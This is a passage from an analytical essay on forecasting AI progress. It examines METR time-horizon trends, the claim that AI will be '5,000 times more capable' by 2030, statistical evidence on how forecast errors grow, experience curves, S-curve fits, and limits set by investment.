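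An hour is a real unit with a true zero, so one time horizon can literally be a hundred times as long as another, whereas ECI scores cannot be compared this way. But the comparison covers only the length of tasks, and METR has repeatedly tried to prevent broader interpretations. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour task may take them much less than two hours.

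A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many uses need a success rate higher than 50 percent. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Measuring a horizon at 99 percent would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and METR's original suite had only about 170 tasks in total.

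The size of the horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's task suite consists mainly of self-contained jobs with clear instructions, which a new employee or contractor could start without background knowledge. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found exponential trends there too, but at different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A hundredfold gain in such a field might only raise its horizon to the current level for software.

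Estimates of individual horizons are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites a later estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The intervals widened because the models had begun to succeed on most of the tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where they fail. By May 2026, METR had warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

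The growth rate is much more robust than the horizons. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Plausible systematic errors changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. If the same is true of the latest estimate, a hundredfold gain takes between 21 and 27 months.

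An error that grows with task length would matter more. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, it would underestimate the length of those tasks and therefore the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. According to the January note, most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a consistent mistake in estimating those times could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

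Even a perfectly measured trend becomes harder to interpret as time horizons approach months and years. People usually do long projects with colleagues, but METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that a model can replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager, or that it needs no feedback at all. METR adds that an AI able to do everything people can do would arguably have an infinite time horizon. On the way to that level, the horizon would pass a hundred, a million and a billion times its present value, so these multiples would be a very poor measure of how much the model had improved.

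### "5,000 times more capable"

The forecast that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 is based on this measure. O'Neill and colleagues expressed METR's 80 percent time horizons as multiples of GPT-4's and extended the fitted trend to 2030. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes a little over seven years, so a trend starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 reaches it in the first half of 2030. The arithmetic is correct, and the resulting forecast is that models in 2030 will have an 80 percent chance of completing software tasks 5,000 times as long as the ones GPT-4 could complete at that rate.

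Turning this into "5,000 times more capable" requires the further assumption that capability is proportional to task length. METR's method ranks models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long those tasks take humans. A model with a longer horizon can usually do harder tasks of this kind, but the method does not establish that a model able to do a ten-hour task has ten times the ability of one that can do a one-hour task. Building a whole house takes thousands of times longer than fitting a door handle, yet it would be strange to call someone who can build a house thousands of times as capable as someone who can only fit door handles.

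In the same paper's box defining artificial general intelligence, O'Neill and colleagues cite a second measure, a framework that scores AI across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scores 27 percent and GPT-5 scores 57 percent, which makes GPT-5 about twice as capable. But on the paper's fitted trend, AI in 2030 would be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 25 times as capable as GPT-4. The framework's scores also stop at 100 percent, so by that measure no future system could be even four times as capable as GPT-4.

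Neither ratio is the true one, because both depend on how capability is measured. The framework's percentages depend on which abilities its designers included and how they weighted them, and the horizon's multiples depend on the choice of human time as the unit. O'Neill and colleagues caution that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Even if it does, "times more capable" would still depend on the choice of measure. A forecast about task length would avoid this problem and keep all the evidence.

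### From capability to value

Most people who hear that AI will be a hundred times better probably expect it to be far more useful, but usefulness has the weakest link to the measured trends. Longer tasks are often worth more, but not reliably, even to a model's user. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate. In its January note, METR calls this unexplained and warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that AI automates. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

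Data from AI companies' own research show how large the gap between tests and work can be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths it infers from test scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this difference is expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's figure also includes the essay's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

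A fixed gap would matter little to a long-range forecast, because even a hundredfold shortfall is fewer than seven doublings, or two years at METR's latest rate. But the essay argues that the gap is growing, which would matter a great deal, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test-based trend predicted. Four months is a short period, however, and researchers who see agents improve may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

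Agents' usefulness also varies sharply within a single job. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Work that requires judgment lacks even a unit of measurement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Over a year, the best models nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", which is real progress on valuable work but can't be expressed as a multiple.

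These gaps all suggest that the trends exaggerate future gains in value. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, that extrapolation can underestimate them just as badly. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to forecast progress on tasks AI can already do at a basic level. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do, or does very badly, and past scores on those tasks provide no useful trend.

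Erdil's main example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu started from research suggesting that language models could affect about 20 percent of work, measured by wages, and that automation would be cost-effective for 23 percent of that, or 4.6 percent of all work. He assumed savings of about 30 percent on labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 15 percent and their productivity rises by 17.6 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 17.6 percent gives 0.8 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that only improves on current language models, but he objects that the list of affected tasks will not stay fixed for ten years.

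Past progress in AI lends some support to his view. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics. OpenAI's mathematical results fit the same pattern, since by its account they came in a rush after an upgrade to a model with lower loss.

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain. He estimates that it performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in the first 30 years of life. The largest AI training runs already exceed the second figure, so developers lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, and developers have used perhaps 10^30 so far. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find another is equally likely to fall in any order of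 magnitude between those two amounts. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. He halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that. Erdil's case against relying on current tasks alone does not need this assumption and is the stronger part of the essay. It gives a reason to expect more from AI than the trends show, but it does not support any particular multiple. A task that AI cannot do at all has a starting value of zero, so a gain on it cannot be expressed as a multiple.

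## How forecast errors grow with the horizon

Even an accurately measured growth rate describes only the past, so the third premise is that the rate will persist over the forecast horizon. The best statistical evidence on this comes from older technologies, whose records are long enough to compare forecasts with outcomes. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) made this comparison for the costs of 53 technologies and found that past trends are a useful guide to the future, but that forecast errors grow quickly with the number of years ahead.

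### A random walk with a trend

The simplest way to extrapolate is to fit a straight line to past costs on a logarithmic chart and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage pushes the cost 20 percent above the line this year, the forecast for next year is back on the line. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that the cost carries on from wherever it is now:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

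Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the average yearly change, or drift, which is negative when the cost is falling. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, which measures how volatile the technology is. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After a shortage, the cost resumes falling at its usual rate but from a higher level, so the shocks accumulate. On average, this assumption also produced more accurate forecasts than the fitted line, especially over short horizons.

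To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add the estimated drift τ times. The forecast can be wrong because of future shocks or because the estimated drift is wrong. Each future shock adds K² to the variance of the error, so τ independent shocks add τK². The drift is an average of m past yearly changes, and its variance is K²/m. A mistake in the drift repeats every year, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². The total variance is K²A, where

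A = τ + τ²/m

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. With ten years of data, A is 7.5 for a five-year forecast, and a third of it comes from the uncertain drift. For a twenty-year forecast, A is 60, and two thirds of it comes from the drift. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the yearly changes between them add up to the total change. An unusual cost in the first or last year therefore shifts the forecast for every future year.

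### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each of the remaining 53, they went back to every possible year in the record, estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This procedure, called hindcasting, gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool steady technologies with erratic ones.

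The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it would be if the shocks were independent, probably because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation, the formula matched the errors well at almost every horizon up to 20 years. However, they chose the strength of the correlation to fit those same errors, so the match is weaker evidence for the formula than it would otherwise be. The correlation they estimated directly from the cost histories was much weaker and fitted the errors worse. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the records were long enough to test this.

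Some of the cost histories contain abrupt changes of trend, so the measured errors include the effects of breakthroughs and plateaus. A forecaster who uses these error ranges still cannot tell when a trend will break, but does allow for breaks typical of past technologies.

The method has also forecast solar panel prices well since Farmer and Lafond published it. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10 percent a year. Extending that trend gives about $0.30 for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical 2023 cost at $0.26, in 2020 dollars. It also reports that the method's forecasts of renewable energy costs have typically stayed within their 95 percent intervals.

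Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Across the 53, Farmer and Lafond fit the line

K = 0.02 + 0.76k

where k is the yearly improvement in logarithmic terms, the same k as in the continuous form of the growth law. They had no prior reason to expect this relationship. One possible explanation they give is that investments in technology trade risk against return, and another is that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. The line fits well overall, but individual technologies can be far from it. Transistors had a K of 0.24, while the line predicts 0.40.

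### What this means for 25 percent a year

Suppose a dollar has bought 25 percent more of a technology each year for ten years, so its cost has fallen by 20 percent a year. Then k is 0.223, and the line gives a K of 0.19. With volatility that high, the amount a dollar buys could grow by 3 to 51 percent in an ordinary year, meaning one within one standard deviation of the average.

The central forecast for five years ahead is 1.25^5, or 3.05×. For the 95 percent range, the logarithmic error is 2.26 × K × √A, or 2.26 × 0.19 × 2.74 = 1.17. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96 because K is estimated from only ten changes. Since e^1.17 is about 3.2, the range runs from the central forecast divided by 3.2 to that forecast multiplied by 3.2. The table gives this range for three horizons, and an approximate range that uses the correlation Farmer and Lafond needed to match their hindcasts.

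| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3× | 0.9× to 10× | 0.7× to 14× |
| 10 | 9× | 1.4× to 63× | 0.7× to 120× |
| 20 | 87× | 3× to 2,400× | 1× to 7,400× |

After five years, the technology might be anywhere from slightly worse to ten times better. After twenty years, the top of the range is almost 800 times the bottom, even if the shocks are independent. A forecast that a trend of 25 percent a year will deliver a hundredfold gain in about two decades is therefore reasonable as a central estimate, but very uncertain. With 30 years of history instead of ten, the twenty-year range narrows to between 9× and 810×.

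Even with ranges this wide, a hundredfold gain within a few years is implausible for a single technology of this kind, which would take twenty years to improve that much at its trend rate. On the same assumptions, the chance of a hundredfold gain within five years is less than one in 10,000 if the shocks are independent and about three in 10,000 if they are correlated. Within ten years, the chance is between 1 and 3 percent.

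If five components each grow 25 percent a year, the central forecast after five years is 265×. The range would be about 20× to 3,500× if their errors were independent, and wider if the components had bad years at the same time. A single trend would have to grow 2.51× a year to reach a hundredfold in five years. For that trend, the line gives a K of 0.72, and with ten years of data the range would be 1.2× to 8,700×. A faster trend raises the central forecast, but on past experience it also makes the outcome much less certain.

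### Small errors in the rate

Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the growth rate exactly. Over twenty compounding steps, growth of 20 percent gives a gain of 38×, 25 percent gives 87×, and 30 percent gives 190×. The twenty steps could be twenty years of growth in one technology or four years of growth in five technologies. Multiplying the gains from several technologies shortens the forecast but does not reduce the effect of an error common to all their growth rates.

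A difference of five percentage points is well within the error of most estimates. With ten years of data and a K of 0.19, the standard error of k is K/√10, or 0.06. Even within one standard error, a measured rate of 25 percent is compatible with true rates from about 18 to 33 percent.

An error in the assumed growth rate affects forecasts of when a technology will reach a given level less than forecasts of how far it will get by a given year. A single technology improving at 20 percent a year takes 25.3 years to reach a hundredfold gain, compared with 20.6 years at 25 percent and 17.5 years at 30 percent. If five components each improve at these rates and their gains multiply, the times are 5.1, 4.1 and 3.5 years. In both cases, lowering the rate from 25 to 20 percent lengthens the time to a hundredfold gain by about 22 percent. The same change reduces the gain by about 56 percent after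 20 years for a single technology, or after four years for five components.

The same thing happens with AI's much faster trends. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that revising the set of tasks lowered the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The shorter doubling time brings a hundredfold increase forward from 24 months to 19, which would matter little to most plans. Over five years, however, it raises the increase from about 110,000-fold to 1.5 million-fold. The drop in doubling time is also larger than any change ErnestScribbler found by varying the human completion times, so the choice of tasks may affect the estimated growth rate more than errors in timing them.

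### Experience curves

A random walk with drift makes progress depend only on time. An older idea is that it depends on production. In 1936, Theodore Wright observed that aircraft became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them, and later researchers found the same pattern in many other products. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is

C = C₀Z^(−w)

where C is the cost of one unit, Z is the total number of units ever produced, and w describes how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate a w of 0.38, so each doubling lowers the cost by 23 percent.

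Tests have found that data on production improves cost forecasts only slightly, though it should help if production causes costs to fall. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared several formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which uses production data, did best, but a simple exponential trend was nearly as accurate. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method. They gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have, and its errors were still only slightly smaller than those of the exponential trend.

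This is because cumulative production usually grows exponentially too. Cumulative solar production has grown by about 37 percent a year, or 0.318 in logarithmic terms. Multiplying this by the w of 0.38 gives a predicted fall in log cost of 0.121 a year, the same as a trend fitted to the costs alone. Annual production can be erratic, but the cumulative total smooths out the fluctuations, so in most of the data its logarithm rises roughly in step with time.

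The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose the growth of cumulative solar production slowed from 37 to 17 percent a year, which halves it in logarithmic terms. The cost would still fall to 30 percent of its present level in ten years under a time trend, but only to 55 percent under Wright's law. Growth has to slow at some point. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if deployment kept growing at its current rate, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036. They forecast a median solar cost in 2050 of $8 per megawatt-hour using the time trend, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible scenarios for deployment.

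Forecasting costs with Wright's law still requires a forecast of production, which can be very uncertain. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, give a 90 percent range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours for the world's yearly solar output in 2050. Production forecasts also depend on the past period chosen. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the total payload sent to orbit keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. The study also runs scenarios based on the past 10 and 30 years. Even so, forecasts based on past data seem to be more accurate than expert judgment, the main alternative. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites 2021 work by Meng and colleagues, who found that experience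 curves predicted the costs of energy technologies better than experts did.

It is hard to tell whether production drives costs down, because falling costs also increase sales. The Second World War provided an unusually good test because military needs, rather than cost, largely determined production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that about half of the fall in wartime costs came from production experience and about half from progress that would have happened anyway. If the same holds elsewhere, a slowdown in production would slow progress without stopping it.

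AI forecasts have a similar problem, with training compute in place of production. Time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019, so a chart of time horizons against dates cannot show whether the growth depends on time or on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the case in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute on a logarithmic scale, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in time horizons. Using a compute projection from OpenAI, they find that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation implies.

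Their result depends on the assumption that AI software cannot keep improving itself without more compute, and they describe their experimental support for the theory as limited. But a forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend without considering compute also makes an assumption, either that compute will keep growing as before or that its growth does not matter.

### From older technologies to AI

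These results apply to AI only to the extent that it resembles the technologies in the data, which were selected partly because they improved. Farmer and Lafond used the full cost histories to decide which technologies were improving, but a forecaster at the time could not have known this. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. The data also come mostly from published experience curves, which researchers are more likely to draw for products that became cheaper. Costs that do not fall are fairly common. Baumgärtner and Farmer found, for example, that wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not declined in almost three decades of data. The hindcasts therefore probably make trends look somewhat more persistent than they are.

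The 53 technologies also improved much more slowly than AI. Thirty-nine of them are chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Only five improved faster than 25 percent a year: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3× a year. The data don't show how long a trend of 4× or 5× a year tends to last, and the relationship between speed and volatility may not hold at those rates.

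The data also measure costs, so they are most relevant to chip price-performance and perhaps to the price of running a model, and least relevant to capability. They do not show that spending, which accounts for most of the growth in training compute, will keep growing. Farmer and Lafond thought their methods could also apply to quantities produced, but their early work suggested that production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. This is a reason to trust the trends in chip quality more than those in chip numbers.

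Records of AI capability are short, and their data points are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They note that Moore's law tracks a physical quantity, whereas each time horizon is estimated with a statistical model. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but they find that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

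Short records also make the growth rate hard to estimate precisely. *Think Fast (2026)* measures time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. When its dataset includes tasks with several rounds of interaction, the estimated doubling time is 319 days, with an interval from 155 to 612 days. A hundredfold increase would take 5.8 years at the central estimate and from 2.8 to 11 years across the interval. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* extrapolates three years ahead, to October 2028, and projects a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

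An interval for a past growth rate, like the one in *Think Fast*, covers only part of the uncertainty about the future. In the random-walk formula, it corresponds to the τ²/m term and leaves out future shocks. Epoch AI's range of 4× to 6× a year for training compute is narrow partly for the same reason and partly because that trend has been fairly steady. If AI is as volatile as the fitted line implies, estimating the trend of 2.51× a year from five yearly changes instead of ten would widen the full five-year range from 1.2×–8,700× to 0.2×–56,000×. AI may well be steadier than that, but a few years of data are not enough to establish it.

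The formula also assumes that the underlying drift stays constant, but for METR's time horizons it seems to have changed. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about 3× a year before 2024 and about 10× a year more recently. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow again once that training takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A hundredfold increase would take 4.2 years at the older rate and two years at the newer one.

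The choice of growth rate remains uncertain even when forecasters use the whole record. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The best public models had already reached about 27 hours by November, though on a newer set of tasks. A longer record should give a more reliable estimate if the trend is constant, but here it gave a forecast that was too low.

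## Whether exponential growth will level off

AI time horizons have recently grown faster than their long-run trend, but as sceptics often point out, every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. A forecaster also needs to know when the flattening will begin, and data from the early part of an S-curve contain very little information about that.

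### The logistic curve

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, r is the initial continuous growth rate, and t₀ is the date when the curve reaches half of L. Yearly increases grow until that date, the inflection point, and shrink afterward. Epidemics often follow roughly this course, because an infection spreads quickly while most people are susceptible and slows as fewer people remain to infect.

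Long before t₀, the formula is almost the same as L e^(r(t − t₀)), a plain exponential. The logistic curve falls below that exponential by the fraction f/L, so at 10 percent of the ceiling it is 10 percent lower. Even at the inflection point, it is still half the exponential. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours, and a few measurements this imprecise are not enough to detect a shortfall of 10 percent. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, even a shortfall of half would look like a delay of 3.6 months.

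The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early data. Suppose two logistic curves start out the same, but one has a ceiling 100 times the present level and the other 1,000 times. Up to today, they differ by less than 1 percent. METR gives this as a reason not to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, since small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

A hundredfold gain, however, is impossible at any growth rate if the present level is above 1 percent of the ceiling. The ceiling hardly matters if the present level is far below 1 percent of it. The table shows how long a hundredfold gain would take for a technology that starts out growing 25 percent a year.

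| Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | 20.6 years |
| 1,000× | 21.1 years |
| 200× | 23.7 years |
| 110× | 31.3 years |
| 100× or less | Never |

A possible ceiling on AI hardware improvement has little bearing on a forecast for the next few years. *AI in 2030*, the Epoch AI report that forecasts a thousandfold increase in training compute, cites a theoretical analysis in which hardware can improve at least 50-fold more. If 50-fold were the true limit rather than a lower bound, hardware alone could never deliver a hundredfold gain. But at the report's figure of 1.3× a year for performance per dollar, chips would need about 15 years to improve 50-fold.

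### A logistic fit to METR's data

METR's time horizon has no obvious ceiling, but it could still level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fits a single logistic curve to METR's original horizon estimates for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, already in the past, whereas METR had reported that its own logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

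The two teams measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. The early models' horizons are so short that errors in them barely count, so the fit depends mostly on the models of 2024 and 2025, whose horizons rose in nearly a straight line. The logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but only the logistic curve was fitted to minimise that number. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

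Their second model offers a reason for the plateau. It treats the horizon h as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × B(t) × (1 + γ₂ × R(t))

B is the ability of the base model, R is the contribution of training models to reason step by step, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. R is zero for models that don't reason. Both B and R follow logistic curves. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until they became too expensive, and reasoning became the main driver after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

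Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves and flexible splines for B and R. The logistic version had the lowest error, but they scored each version on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. They offer the result as a competing hypothesis, not as a forecast, and consider continued exponential growth plausible too. Later data can still test what both fits predict.

### Results since the fit

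A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, came out two months after the inflection point of the single-curve fit, so the fit's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, but the preprint, dated 9 February 2026, left that model out. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and even the low end of Lee's interval for it, 5 hours, is above the implied ceiling.

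In the two-part model, the horizon could still grow after June 2026, but by less than fourfold, because the reasoning term could at most double and the base term, long past its own inflection point, had less than a doubling left. The model's level in July 2026 was close to METR's older trend, which reaches roughly seven hours by then if it starts from GPT-5 and doubles every seven months. The ceiling would therefore be below about 27 hours, and probably far below, since base ability should have been nearly flat by then. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models had already reached 27 hours by November. They used newer tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but there was no sign of the predicted plateau.

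The growth rates are also evidence against a single S-curve, because growth has sped up and the growth rate of a logistic curve can only fall. With its revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record but 131 days since 2023. A second S-curve starting on top of the first could produce that pattern, so the two-part explanation is still possible.

Evidence from inside AI companies is less uniform. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, including results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it cautioned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. At OpenAI, agents' success on research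 tasks that take people four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes the main evidence of a slowdown, a lag in OpenAI's real-work horizon, but the horizon kept growing during those four months, only more slowly.

### Successive technologies

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026; a sigmoid is an S-curve) uses the logistic fit as its main example of a mistimed prediction. It also cites United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise and official forecasts that solar installation was about to level off. In each case, the forecasters were right that the trend must eventually end but had no good way to tell when.

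Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they are evidence that it is hard to predict when growth will level off, but not that levelling off is rare. His history of the airspeed record is more informative. Propeller aircraft improved until they approached their limits, then turbojets replaced them and improved too. Each technology followed something like an S-curve, but the record kept rising until it reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when the last technology hit its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one.

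Ge and colleagues describe much the same process mathematically. They prove that multiplying several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points gives exponential growth at first, then slower growth as each curve flattens, and finally a plateau. With two equal curves, the growth rate roughly halves after the first inflection point and falls to zero after the second. Exponential growth therefore continues only if new technologies keep arriving as gains from the old ones level off. Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that new ones will keep arriving, while Alexander sees no reason to expect them to stop now.

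Evidence from base models gives some support to both views. In Cotra and Denain's analysis, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly until early 2026 and much faster afterwards. The slow period fits the claim that base ability was flattening. Ge and colleagues may have been right about that slowdown, but their model did not allow for base ability to start growing quickly again.

Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for a trend whose causes are a complete mystery. Under this law, a trend should last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *s*) of lasting another *s* years. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula then gives a 78 percent chance that the trend lasts the two years needed for a hundredfold longer time horizon, but only a 25 percent chance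 that it lasts the 20.6 years needed if the horizon grows 25 percent a year.

These probabilities depend heavily on the start date. If the current trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, its chance of lasting two more years is only about even. Alexander recommends the rule only where forecasters know nothing about the causes, and prefers to model the process where possible. Forecasters know a good deal about the causes of growth in training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, finds that this growth relied mainly on larger machines. The biggest now contain over 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A shortage of money, chips, power or time to build could slow that growth.

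### Money

*AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, examines these limits and finds no compelling reason for any of them to stop the trend before 2030. Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty. If the trends of 2025 continued, the cluster of chips for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI argues that revenue could justify this cost if it kept tripling every year, and that companies' plans already supported further growth until 2028.

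Since then, at least one company's revenue has grown faster than the report assumed. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which calls that pace almost certainly unsustainable. But AI spending is now so large that the size of the economy could limit its growth. The same essay projects that capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product.

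Spending on AI is close to 1 percent of gross world product, so a hundredfold increase would take essentially everything the world now produces. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If all AI spending grew at that rate, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8 percent of today's gross world product. Spending could keep growing this fast for a few years, but not for a decade unless AI made the world economy grow much faster.

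The companies' own finances may limit growth sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building. Growth could continue, but it would depend more on what lenders and investors believe about AI.

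### Chips

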